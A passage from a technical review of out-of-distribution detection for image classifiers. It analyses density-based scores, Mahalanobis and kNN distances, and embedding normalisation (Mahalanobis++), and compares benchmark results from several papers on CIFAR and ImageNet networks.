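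Holding the shape of the distribution fixed does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. The construction warps the space so that the data are uniform, rotates a small region containing both points by half a turn, and then undoes the warp. The rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge. A standard Gaussian stays a standard Gaussian, but an inlier and an outlier can change places. The two-sided test fails in the same way because it also depends only on the density.

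These transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design inputs to defeat a density method. But ordinary coordinates can also give odd results. In one of their examples, about one pixel in 1,000 is white and the rest are shades of black, spread evenly over a range of colours. The white pixels occupy a range with a thousandth of the volume of the black range, so both have the same density. A density threshold therefore does not flag the white pixels, though it does flag a particular dark grey that looks almost black.

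Training shapes the coordinates of an embedding to separate classes. With 512 coordinates and ten classes, at least 502 directions have no effect on any class score. Bending or stretching the embeddings along those directions would leave every prediction unchanged, but it could substantially change how inputs rank by density. On the CIFAR-10 network that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, detection with the Mahalanobis distance relied mainly on directions that contributed little to classification.

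If every embedding goes through the same invertible linear map, the density changes by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. The Mahalanobis distance does not change, because the fitted covariance transforms with the data. The kNN ranking can change, since stretching one direction can change which training embeddings are closest. Nonlinear changes can alter both scores, and two networks with the same accuracy can differ by such a change.

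Low density at a given layer is evidence that an input is unfamiliar only if training happened to make the network map unfamiliar inputs to regions where familiar ones are sparse.

### The missing alternative

A detector has to decide between two explanations of an embedding h, one that it came from the ID distribution and the other that it came from an OOD distribution. If both densities are known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, gives the best test, which is to flag h when the ratio

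p_out(h) / p_in(h)

exceeds a threshold. No other test catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. A threshold on p_in alone uses only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference in one dimension, with ID inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is e^(2x − 2), so larger values of x are always stronger evidence of OOD. The ratio is 0.0003 at x = −3 and about 55 at x = 3. But the ID density is the same at both points, so a threshold on it classifies them the same way. The ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%, compared with 92.1% for the ratio. A deliberately bad model of the ID data, a Gaussian with a very large negative mean, could also reach 92.1%, because its density falls steadily as x rises.

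They found a similar conflict in real embeddings. They fitted the class Gaussians that the Mahalanobis distance uses to ImageNet embeddings from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fitted the in-distribution data worse, but out-of-distribution detection steadily improved.

A density threshold is optimal if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, because the numerator of the ratio is then constant. Le Lan and Dinh trace this interpretation to Bishop, an early advocate of density thresholds. OOD waiting times that are uniform in x are not uniform in z, so choosing coordinates for the threshold means making an assumption about the OOD inputs. The density ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

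Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof by other researchers that no test can guarantee better results than chance if nothing is known about the OOD distribution. Whatever region a test accepts, some OOD distribution could fall inside it.

### The theorem for nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues prove that their kNN detector makes the same decisions as an estimated version of the optimal classifier, which accepts an input when its probability of being ID is at least β. They assume that a share ε of test inputs is OOD, and that OOD embeddings are uniformly distributed, with estimated density ĉ₀, wherever the estimated ID density is below a cut-off t, and occur nowhere else.

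By Bayes' rule, the estimated probability that an embedding in this low-density region is ID is

(1 − ε) p̂_in / [(1 − ε) p̂_in + ε ĉ₀]

This probability is below β exactly when p̂_in is below βεĉ₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)], and the theorem sets t to this value. Every embedding in the low-density region therefore has a probability below β and gets flagged, while every embedding outside it has a probability of 1 because OOD inputs never occur there. A threshold on the estimated density is equivalent to one on the kNN distance, which completes the proof.

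Sun and colleagues assume much of what they conclude. They write in their proof that they chose the cut-off to satisfy the theorem. The cut-off matters less than the assumption of uniformity, because a density threshold would also be optimal if OOD inputs were uniform over the whole space. The theorem does not apply if OOD embeddings gather in a dense part of the ID data, as near-OOD inputs may.

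The paper's own results suggest that real OOD embeddings are far from uniformly distributed. The ImageNet embeddings lie on a sphere in 2,048 dimensions. A point drawn uniformly from that sphere would almost certainly be within 8 degrees of a right angle to all 1.28 million training embeddings, so the detector should easily reject it. But the detector accepted more than half of the real OOD images.

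The theorem also compares the detector with a classifier that uses estimated densities, which can be far from the true ones when the data has many dimensions. Sun and colleagues say that the uniform assumption expresses ignorance about OOD inputs, and that their experiments on particular datasets complement the theory.

### The guarantees for Gaussian features

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the tied Gaussian model with equally common classes. Their score, GEM, adds up the densities of all the classes instead of using only the nearest:

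GEM(h) = log of the sum over classes c of exp(−½ × squared Mahalanobis distance to μ_c)

If the model is correct, the GEM score equals the log-density plus a constant. GEM provably matches the "ideal classifier", and the Mahalanobis distance provably does not. But the ideal classifier is defined as a threshold on the in-distribution (ID) density, so the proof shows that GEM computes the density correctly, not that density is the right score. The difference between the two methods hardly mattered in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM and 57.01% for the Mahalanobis distance.

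Their detection guarantees do specify an OOD distribution, a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the ID classes. The guarantees concern the gap between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs, where the score is the sum inside the logarithm. One bound shows that this gap vanishes as the OOD mean approaches the class means. The other shows that the average OOD score goes to zero as the OOD mean moves away from all of them. This second bound is loose in high dimensions. With D coordinates, it is almost uninformative until the OOD mean is about 2√D from the class means in Mahalanobis distance (45 for D = 512), although detection can be easy at much shorter distances.

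Morteza and Li also report that detection gets harder with more dimensions, even when the distance between the means stays the same. A simplified version of their simulation, with one ID class and an OOD mean 10 standard deviations away, shows why. The table gives its FPR95, calculated from the Gaussian formulas.

| Coordinates | Density threshold | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | less than 0.1% | practically 0% |
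| 512 | about 11% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | about 31% | practically 0% |

The ratio depends only on an input's position along the line between the two means, which are 10 standard deviations apart, so extra coordinates don't affect it. The density threshold is also affected by noise in every other direction, as the Mahalanobis distance was in the simulation by Ren and colleagues. The difficulty in high dimensions comes from not knowing which direction separates the two means.

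The paper also concludes that detection gets harder with more classes, but this result depends on where the OOD data are. In the simulation, the class means lie at a distance r from the origin in perpendicular directions, and the OOD mean is at the origin. Each class mean is then r from the OOD mean but 1.41r from every other class mean. Each additional class therefore raises the average score of OOD inputs by more than that of ID inputs. OOD data away from the origin could be far from most of the new classes, and their average score would then rise much less.

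### Partial repairs

A density ratio compares an input's density under the training distribution with its density under an alternative. This removes the dependence on coordinates and supplies the missing comparison, provided the alternative is reasonable. The relative Mahalanobis distance is such a ratio, with a Gaussian fitted to all the training data as the alternative. Other methods build a background distribution from distorted copies of the training inputs. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on perturbed inputs as stand-ins for out-of-distribution (OOD) data fail on certain OOD datasets, and proposed a likelihood-ratio score that needs neither these stand-ins nor a second model. A change of coordinates leaves the ratio of two fixed densities unchanged, but fitting new Gaussians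 to nonlinearly transformed embeddings can change it.

Two-sided tests catch inputs that are unusually close to the centre, and they need no OOD data. However, their results still depend on the coordinates used. If the waiting times are recorded as u, every wait has the same log-density, so every wait passes. Two-sided tests are also the wrong choice when OOD inputs are always too far from the centre, because they use part of the allowed false-alarm rate to reject ID inputs near the centre.

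The remaining option is to choose features for which OOD inputs do land in sparse regions. A simple density threshold or kNN distance can then work well, despite the theorems about the worst case. Le Lan and Dinh argue that identifying suitable features requires some prior knowledge, for example of how anomalies are distributed, even if every coordinate represents a meaningful property of the input. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough. For example, OOD embeddings can be mistaken for ID because they are often shorter than ID embeddings, and dividing every embedding by its length removes that error.

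## Measurements of learned embeddings: do they fit the assumptions?

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the embeddings of each class are Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance. Sun and colleagues checked the first assumption with the Henze-Zirkler test, which measures how far a sample departs from a multivariate Gaussian. The test rejected it for each class at the 5% significance level, which they gave as a reason to use nearest neighbours instead.

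The rejection was almost certain. Their main networks were ResNets, whose embeddings are averages of ReLU outputs, so no coordinate can be negative, whereas a Gaussian gives negative values some probability. A large sample also makes a test sensitive to harmless departures from a Gaussian. For example, Student's t distribution with 34 degrees of freedom puts 4.7% of samples more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian. With 5,000 examples, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, a standard test of tail weight would usually reject the hypothesis that such data are Gaussian.

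A detector only has to rank OOD inputs above ID inputs, and a Gaussian that fits imperfectly may still do that. On the standard CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues used, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted 9.2% of house-number images as ID at the usual threshold, compared with 28.0% for kNN distance. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis distance did worse, with 83.5% accepted compared with 47.8% for kNN. Explaining results like these requires knowing how the embeddings depart from a Gaussian and whether the departure affects the ranking.

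### Embedding lengths

The most informative measurement so far is of embedding length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) starts from two image models that classify ImageNet well but differ greatly at OOD detection. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and a ViT trained with the augreg ("augmentation and regularisation") recipe labels 84.5% correctly. With the Mahalanobis distance, however, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, an OOD set cleaned of ImageNet objects, while the ViT had 31.3%.

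If the embeddings of a class were Gaussian, they would all have nearly the same length. The squared length of a Gaussian vector averages

‖μ‖² + λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D

where μ is the class mean and the λ_j are the variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance. Its variance is the sum of 2λ_j² + 4μ_j²λ_j over all directions, where μ_j is the mean's coordinate in direction j. Suppose there are 1,024 directions, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The squared length then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so the length is about 45 and typically varies by only 2%.

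Real covariances are less even, which allows more variation in length. To account for this, Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2's embeddings for the Mahalanobis distance. The lengths of these samples still varied little within each class, whereas the real lengths had heavy tails and their averages differed strongly between classes. In the augreg ViT, the real lengths were distributed roughly as expected under a Gaussian.

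A shared covariance fits poorly when classes differ in embedding length. Suppose the embeddings of two equally common classes spread over the same range of angles, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians in each sideways direction, but have lengths of 20 and 10. Their sideways standard deviations are then 2 and 1, so their variances are 4 and 1, which the shared covariance averages to 2.5. An ordinary member of the long class gets a squared distance 1.6 times the correct value, and an ordinary member of the short class gets 0.4 times the correct value. The threshold must be high enough to accept most of the long class, so it also accepts OOD inputs that are well outside the short class.

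On SwinV2, longer embeddings had larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. To test the effect of length alone, Müller and Hein multiplied every OOD embedding by a constant and left the ID embeddings unchanged. Doubling the length made the detector reject every OOD image. Halving it made the detector accept them all, although their directions had not changed, and so did setting the constant to zero, which turns every OOD embedding into the zero vector.

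The formula for the distance shows how this can happen. For an embedding h multiplied by α, the squared distance to the mean of class c is

α² hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2α hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

Suppose the first product, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, is 1,000, the middle one is zero, and the last is 300. The squared distance is then 1,300 at the original length, 4,300 at twice the length, 550 at half the length and 300 at zero. Ordinary ID embeddings in 1,024 dimensions have squared distances of about 1,024, so the two shorter versions look more typical than real data. As before, the distance is smallest near the centre of the Gaussian, where there is almost no data. The zero vector resembles no training embedding, but it is close to the class means compared with the spread around them.

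### What normalisation changes

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every embedding by its length:

ĥ = h/‖h‖

The method computes the class means and tied covariance from the normalised training embeddings, then normalises each new embedding and scores it with the usual Mahalanobis formula. It needs no retraining or tuning. In the example with lengths of 20 and 10, both classes have a sideways standard deviation of 0.1 after normalisation, so one covariance fits both.

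To measure how well a shared covariance fits, they rescaled the embeddings so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction. They then averaged the squared difference between each class's variance and 1 over random directions and all classes. A score of 0 means that every class has the shared covariance. On SwinV2, normalisation reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.12, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by 35% instead of 51%. Sampling error explains little of either score, because it would add only about 0.002 for Gaussian classes with about 1,281 images each.

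The table compares this mismatch with FPR95 on NINCO for six models, before and after normalisation. The two augreg ViTs come from the same pretrained network and differ only in their fine-tuning.

| Model | Variance mismatch | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 30.3% → 22.4% |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 → 0.08 | 57.2% → 35.8% |
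| ViT-B, augreg, changed fine-tuning | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |

Normalisation reduced both the mismatch and the error rate in each of the first five models. Across models, however, the mismatch predicts the error rate poorly. Before normalisation, ConvNeXtV2 had a larger mismatch than the ViT with CLIP pretraining but little more than half the FPR95. A poor fit can therefore explain why normalisation helps a given model, but not why one model detects OOD inputs better than another.

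Müller and Hein also used quantile plots, which compare the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a Gaussian. A Gaussian sample gives a straight line. They plotted deviations from the class means along three directions per model. SwinV2 and DeiT3 had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would, and normalisation brought both closer to the line. Plots along three directions cannot show that the embeddings are jointly Gaussian. Normalised embeddings cannot be exactly Gaussian because they all lie on a sphere, so they would still fail a strict normality test, even though the distance works much better after normalisation.

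After normalisation, the ID images that the detector wrongly flagged came from more classes, but their spread was still uneven. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID test images, the flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalisation and 728 after it. If every image had the same 5% chance of being flagged, they would come from about 900 classes.

Normalisation helped most clearly on synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 simple tests from noise, plain colours and similar images, which any detector should reject. A detector counts as failing a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. With the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2 failed 10 of the 17 tests, a ViT with CLIP pretraining failed 14, and a ConvNeXtV2 failed 5. With normalisation, all three passed every test. Images with little variation tend to produce weak activations and so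 short embeddings, which the unnormalised distance wrongly scores as typical.

Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 on 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions are augreg ViTs, whose embedding lengths varied little and had no visible relation to the score, so there was nothing to correct. Fine-tuning the table's other augreg ViT with a different learning rate and different image augmentation made it slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its lengths varied widely and its FPR95 on NINCO was more than twice as high. Müller and Hein don't know why the original recipe produces such well-behaved embeddings.

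The third exception, a ResNet-50, shows that embedding length can also be useful. Normalisation reduced its average FPR95 on near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%. If OOD embeddings are longer than ID embeddings, the difference in length helps the unnormalised distance separate them, and normalisation removes that difference.

### Length and nearest neighbours

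The kNN distance doesn't use a covariance matrix, but it also depends on the length of the embeddings. Sun and colleagues tested it with and without normalisation on an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss. Without normalisation, the detector accepted almost every OOD image. Normalisation reduced the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%.

Suppose an ID embedding of length 20 has nearest neighbours of the same length at an angle of 20°. Their distance from it is 2 × 20 × sin 10°, or 6.9. Suppose also that an OOD embedding of length 5 has unusually short training embeddings, of length 6, as its nearest neighbours, at an angle of 60°. Their distance from it is √(5² + 6² − 2 × 5 × 6 × cos 60°), or 5.6, so the OOD input looks more typical than the ID one. After normalisation, the distances are 0.35 for the ID input and 1 for the OOD input.

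The 61 points may be an extreme case, because the ablation used a single network and contrastive training itself uses normalised vectors. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance also performed poorly without normalisation on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. Its average FPR95 was 95.5%, compared with 44.5% with normalisation.

Sun and colleagues attribute their result to ID embeddings being longer than OOD embeddings on their network, which puts ID embeddings far from one another. They cite other studies that found the same difference in length, and some detectors treat a short embedding as a sign that an input is OOD. Müller and Hein found that OOD embeddings are not always shorter. In a range of ImageNet models, with and without extra pretraining, natural images from NINCO often had longer embeddings than ImageNet images, though noise tended to have shorter ones.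 Müller and Hein suggest that detectors based on length may need special training to work.

This is compatible with their diagnosis of SwinV2, where short OOD embeddings pass as ID. OOD embeddings can be longer on average and still include many that are short compared with those of the longest ID classes, which raise the threshold. Normalisation helps whichever group is longer, because it removes the effect of length. A rule that treats short embeddings as suspicious works only if OOD embeddings tend to be shorter than ID ones.

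### Why the distance works despite a poor fit

Kamoi and Kobayashi had already asked why the Mahalanobis distance performs so well when its assumption of a shared covariance is implausible. When they trained a digit classifier with only two-dimensional embeddings, the contours of the fitted Gaussians clearly did not match the classes. They suspected that the distance works because the embeddings of real networks have many more dimensions than classification needs.

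Their CIFAR-10 network, on which the low-variance directions contributed most to detection, fits this explanation. The nine directions with the highest variance contained about 70% of the variance around the class means, but house-number images also varied more than CIFAR-10 images in directions where CIFAR-10 images hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance amplifies those differences, so it had a higher AUROC than the Euclidean distance (93.9% compared with 89.3%). The classes can therefore have the wrong shape in the few directions that separate them without harming detection much, because detection relies mostly on the other directions.

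This also suggested that the Mahalanobis distance and scores based on output probabilities use different information, and that combining them should therefore help. In a test with a network trained on CIFAR-100, and with Tiny ImageNet as OOD data not used for tuning, ODIN, which adjusts the output probabilities, had an AUROC of 68.2%. A Mahalanobis distance based on a single Gaussian had 74.1%, and the two combined had 86.3%.

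Under this explanation, the distance still has the length problem, because multiplying an embedding by a constant changes its coordinates in every direction, including those with little variance. The explanation also comes from work on small images and networks. Müller and Hein found smaller gains from normalisation on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, and suspect that the Gaussian assumptions fail less badly at the smaller scale.

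### Can geometry predict which models work?

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID embeddings that predict how well the Mahalanobis distance will work on a model. Such a property would be useful because measuring it requires no OOD data.

They first measured the separation in each direction, which is the direction's average contribution to the squared distance for OOD inputs minus its average contribution for ID inputs. Large separations did not guarantee good detection. A version of the image model BEiT-v2 fine-tuned on ImageNet had larger separations in many directions than a version fine-tuned on a bigger dataset, but it detected OOD images no better. The averages don't show how much scores vary from one input to another. If the separation grows by 100 but the scores of ID inputs also vary much more, the threshold has to rise and the larger separation may not improve detection.

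They then compared many summaries of the embeddings with detection performance across models. The best single predictor combined two of them. One is the local intrinsic dimension m, estimated from the distances r_1, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

m = 1 / [average of log(r_k / r_j) over j = 1, …, k]

If data vary in 20 directions, this average is about 1/20, so neighbours are typically about 5% closer than the k-th one. Janiak and colleagues used k = 50 and averaged m over the dataset. The other summary, s, is the slope of a line fitted to log λ_1, log λ_2, and so on, and measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from one eigenvector to the next. If each variance is 0.5% smaller than the one before, |s| is about 0.005. With m = 20, m|s| is then 0.1, which is typical of the models they plotted.

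Janiak and colleagues report that models with a smaller product tended to have a lower FPR95. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was about 0.85 in absolute value. They describe the product as a trade-off in which classes need to be compact when the data vary in few directions, but can be looser when the data vary in more. This would explain why one factor can compensate for the other, but not why a smaller product is better.

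A second argument in the paper helps more. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared Euclidean distance from the class mean times a "stretch" factor that depends on direction. In the earlier two-class example, where the variances were 4 and 0.25, the stretch was 16 times as large in one direction as in the other. If the variances are more equal, ID inputs at the same Euclidean distance get more similar scores, so fewer get extreme scores and the threshold can be lower.

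Janiak and colleagues measured this instability as the variance of the log-score among ID inputs. Rotating the deviations changed their stretch but not their lengths, and spreading every deviation over the eigenvectors in the same way removed the variation in stretch. These results confirm the algebra, but they don't test whether lower instability improves detection. A formula with three coefficients, fitted separately to each model, predicted only roughly how rescaling the embeddings changed instability. The median rank correlation between its predictions and the measured values was 0.54, and the results varied widely between models.

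### Adjustable normalisation

Full normalisation makes all lengths equal, and no normalisation leaves them as they are. Janiak and colleagues allow intermediate and more extreme choices:

φ_β(h) = h/‖h‖^β

Dividing h by ‖h‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖h‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves h unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. If two embeddings have lengths of 4 and 16, β = 0.5 narrows the gap by changing the lengths to 2 and 4, while β = −1 widens it by changing them to 16 and 256. With β = 2, the longer embedding becomes the shorter one.

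The best β varied widely between models and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Because the best value can differ between OOD sets when the ID data are the same, no rule based only on ID data can find it for every set. Janiak and colleagues instead choose one β per model. They compute m|s| for a range of β between −2 and 2, and pick the interior β at which m|s| differs most from the average of its two endpoint values.

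Across twelve ImageNet models and five OOD sets, this rule gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for β = 1 and 37.2% for β = 0. Most of the gain over β = 1 came from near-OOD sets, where FPR95 fell from 59.0% to 57.8%. On far-OOD sets it fell from 20.6% to 20.2%. The rule's main advantage may be that it avoids the harm full normalisation does to some models. On two ViTs, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the rule kept it at 35.8% and 25.3%. On one EVA-02 model, the rule did worse than full normalisation (39.5% compared with 38.2%).

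Across models, a smaller product goes with better detection, but within a model the rule usually picks the β with the largest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between unmodified models does not necessarily identify the best setting for one of them. Models differ in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning, any of which could affect both the geometry and the detection rate. Models from the same family are also not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

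A correlation like this can help someone choose between existing models before they have any OOD data, but it cannot show that changing a model's geometry will improve detection. Experiments that change one thing at a time, for example by multiplying OOD embeddings by a constant, give stronger evidence about causes. The correlation may not hold in other settings, since Janiak and colleagues studied only image models with ImageNet as the ID data.

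### Do tight classes help?

Long training tends to pull the embeddings of each class towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Real networks approach but do not reach the ideal case, in which the variation within classes disappears and the class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The angle is about 96° with 10 classes and almost exactly 90° with 1,000.

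*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the pattern to improve Mahalanobis++. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kim and Yoon sorted each input's distances to all the class means. ID inputs were close to one mean and about equally far from the rest. OOD inputs were fairly far from all of them, and their nearest mean stood out less. The distances therefore had a higher variance across classes for ID inputs, and MahaVar combines this variance with the distance to the nearest class.

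Suppose there are ten classes, and an ID input has a squared distance of 200 to one mean and 1,000 to the other nine. The variance of these squared distances is 0.1 × 0.9 × 800², or 57,600. An OOD input with a squared distance of 700 to one mean and 900 to the others has a variance of 3,600. With 1,000 classes, the single close class has much less influence, and the variances fall to about 640 and 40. Small differences among the other 999 distances could then hide the difference between the ID and OOD variances. ImageNet poses another difficulty, according to Kim and Yoon, because 1,000 equally separated means need at least 999 dimensions, while ViT-B has 768. They observed a weaker difference in variance there but report that MahaVar still improved on the other Mahalanobis scores on both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet.

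The theoretical guarantee assumes that every ID input, including new ones, lies within a fixed distance of its class mean. Collapse of the training embeddings does not ensure this, because new inputs usually lie farther from their class means than training inputs do. An OOD input that lands inside a tight class would be close to one class mean and far from many others, so the variance of its distances would make it look more typical.

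MahaVar uses whatever collapse a network already has. More collapse might improve detection, because tighter classes make any given deviation larger relative to the normal spread. But a network that keeps only the differences between classes may also discard what distinguishes OOD inputs. The means of ten classes can differ in at most nine directions, and on Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, using the top nine directions detected house numbers less well than using the other 503.

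Müller and Hein report results for two ResNet-50s that can be roughly compared, one with standard training and one with contrastive training, which packs classes more tightly. The table gives each model's FPR95 on near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Score | Standard training, near / far | Contrastive training, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 75.5% / 32.2% | 98.2% / 93.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 65.4% / 43.0% | 71.3% / 26.6% |
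| kNN | 88.3% / 54.2% | 77.3% / 26.8% |

Contrastive training helped the kNN distance on both kinds of OOD data. It helped Mahalanobis++ on far-OOD data but hurt it on near-OOD data, and it made the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance almost useless. The contrastively trained network is also less accurate than the standard one (78.7% vs. 80.9%), so tightness may not be the only cause.

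## Benchmark comparisons of the two estimates

Sun and colleagues found that the kNN distance detects OOD images better than the Mahalanobis distance, while Müller and Hein found the reverse. Differences in normalisation explain part of the disagreement, and the choice of network also matters.

### Early results for the Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with scores based on a network's output. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD data. The table gives the share of these photographs each score detected when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. FPR95 is 100% minus this share.

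| Score | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis, perturbed input | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 96.4% |

The 96.4% depended on tuning with house-number images, including using them to fit the logistic regression that sets the layer weights. When Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarial images instead, detection fell to 75.8%. ODIN, which also needs tuning, fell further, to 40.3%. On a CIFAR-100 network, the same change cut the Mahalanobis result from 91.9% to 41.9%.

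The last-layer score of 54.5% is therefore the fairest one to compare with later results, which mostly come from scores that need no OOD data. It beat softmax confidence but not tuned ODIN.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

Sun and colleagues tested both estimates on networks with standard training. For networks with contrastive training, they compared the kNN distance with SSD+, which combines contrastive training with a Mahalanobis distance. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

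| Network | Training data | Mahalanobis or SSD+ | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-18, contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | ImageNet | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | ImageNet | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 63.2% | 38.0% |

The kNN distance did better in every row, but the CIFAR-10 result depended on the choice of OOD sets. On the standard network, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets. On iSUN, a set of scenes, it accepted only 6.0% of images, compared with 24.7% for the kNN distance. Its average was worse because it did very badly on two other sets of scenes, Places and LSUN. On LSUN, it accepted 67.7% of images, compared with 18.5% for the kNN distance.

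Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models on five OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which contains categories that resemble ImageNet's. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O, a varied collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95 averaged over all 44 models.

| Score | Near | Far | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
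| kNN | 69.5% | 35.1% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 53.3% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 than the kNN distance on all 44 models. Without normalisation, the Mahalanobis distance still beat the kNN distance on 35 of them, though the kNN distance used normalised embeddings.

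The relative distance did better than the plain distance on near-OOD data and slightly worse on far-OOD data. With normalised embeddings, it was no longer better on near-OOD data and was 6.3 points worse on far-OOD data. Normalisation may correct some of the same errors as the subtraction while discarding less information about far-OOD inputs.

### Does normalisation explain the disagreement?

Sun and colleagues normalised embeddings for the kNN distance but do not say whether they did so for the Mahalanobis distance. If they did not, only the kNN distance benefited from a correction that often helps both scores. Müller and Hein report the Mahalanobis distance with and without normalisation on similar networks, so their results can be used to test this explanation.

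| Network | Training data | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-34, contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-34, standard | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | ImageNet | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50, standard | ImageNet | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |

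The first five rows support the explanation. In each, the kNN distance beats the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, and normalisation removes all or nearly all of that lead. The two normalised scores are almost tied for the ResNet-18, the same architecture that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

Mahalanobis++ and the kNN distance are also almost tied on the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, where the kNN distance is ahead by 0.07 points. Mahalanobis++ has the higher AUROC on that network, at 82.2% compared with 81.5%. Across eight CIFAR-100 networks, the average FPR95 was 44.1% for Mahalanobis++, 50.9% for the kNN distance and 52.5% for the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance. The kNN distance therefore did better than the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR data in both papers, though the gap was much smaller in Müller and Hein's.

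The last row does not fit the pattern. On a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than the kNN distance even without normalisation, and normalisation made it slightly worse. Sun and colleagues had found the Mahalanobis distance 33 points behind the kNN distance on a network with the same architecture.

Different OOD sets can explain only part of this. Both papers used iNaturalist and Textures. Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 76.4% for the Mahalanobis distance on these two sets, while Müller and Hein measured an average of 32.2% on the same two sets and OpenImages-O. Müller and Hein's average for iNaturalist and Textures alone was therefore at most 48.3%, the value it would have if the FPR95 on OpenImages-O were 0%.

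The two ResNet-50s were also trained differently. One labels 75.1% of ImageNet images correctly and the other 80.9%, and training can strongly affect the lengths of embeddings. On the less accurate network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 42% on photographs of scenes, which is worse than guessing. The scenes therefore tended to land closer to the class means than ordinary ImageNet images did. Short OOD embeddings would produce this pattern, in which case normalisation might have helped. Neither paper reports Mahalanobis++ on that network, so this explanation is untested there.

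### Why did SSD+ lose?

The normalisation explanation is harder to apply to SSD+. According to Müller and Hein, SSD+ trains a network with a contrastive loss, which implicitly normalises the embeddings, and then groups the normalised training embeddings into clusters. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster centre, using a covariance shared by all clusters. If Sun and colleagues followed this procedure, both methods in their contrastive comparison used normalised embeddings.

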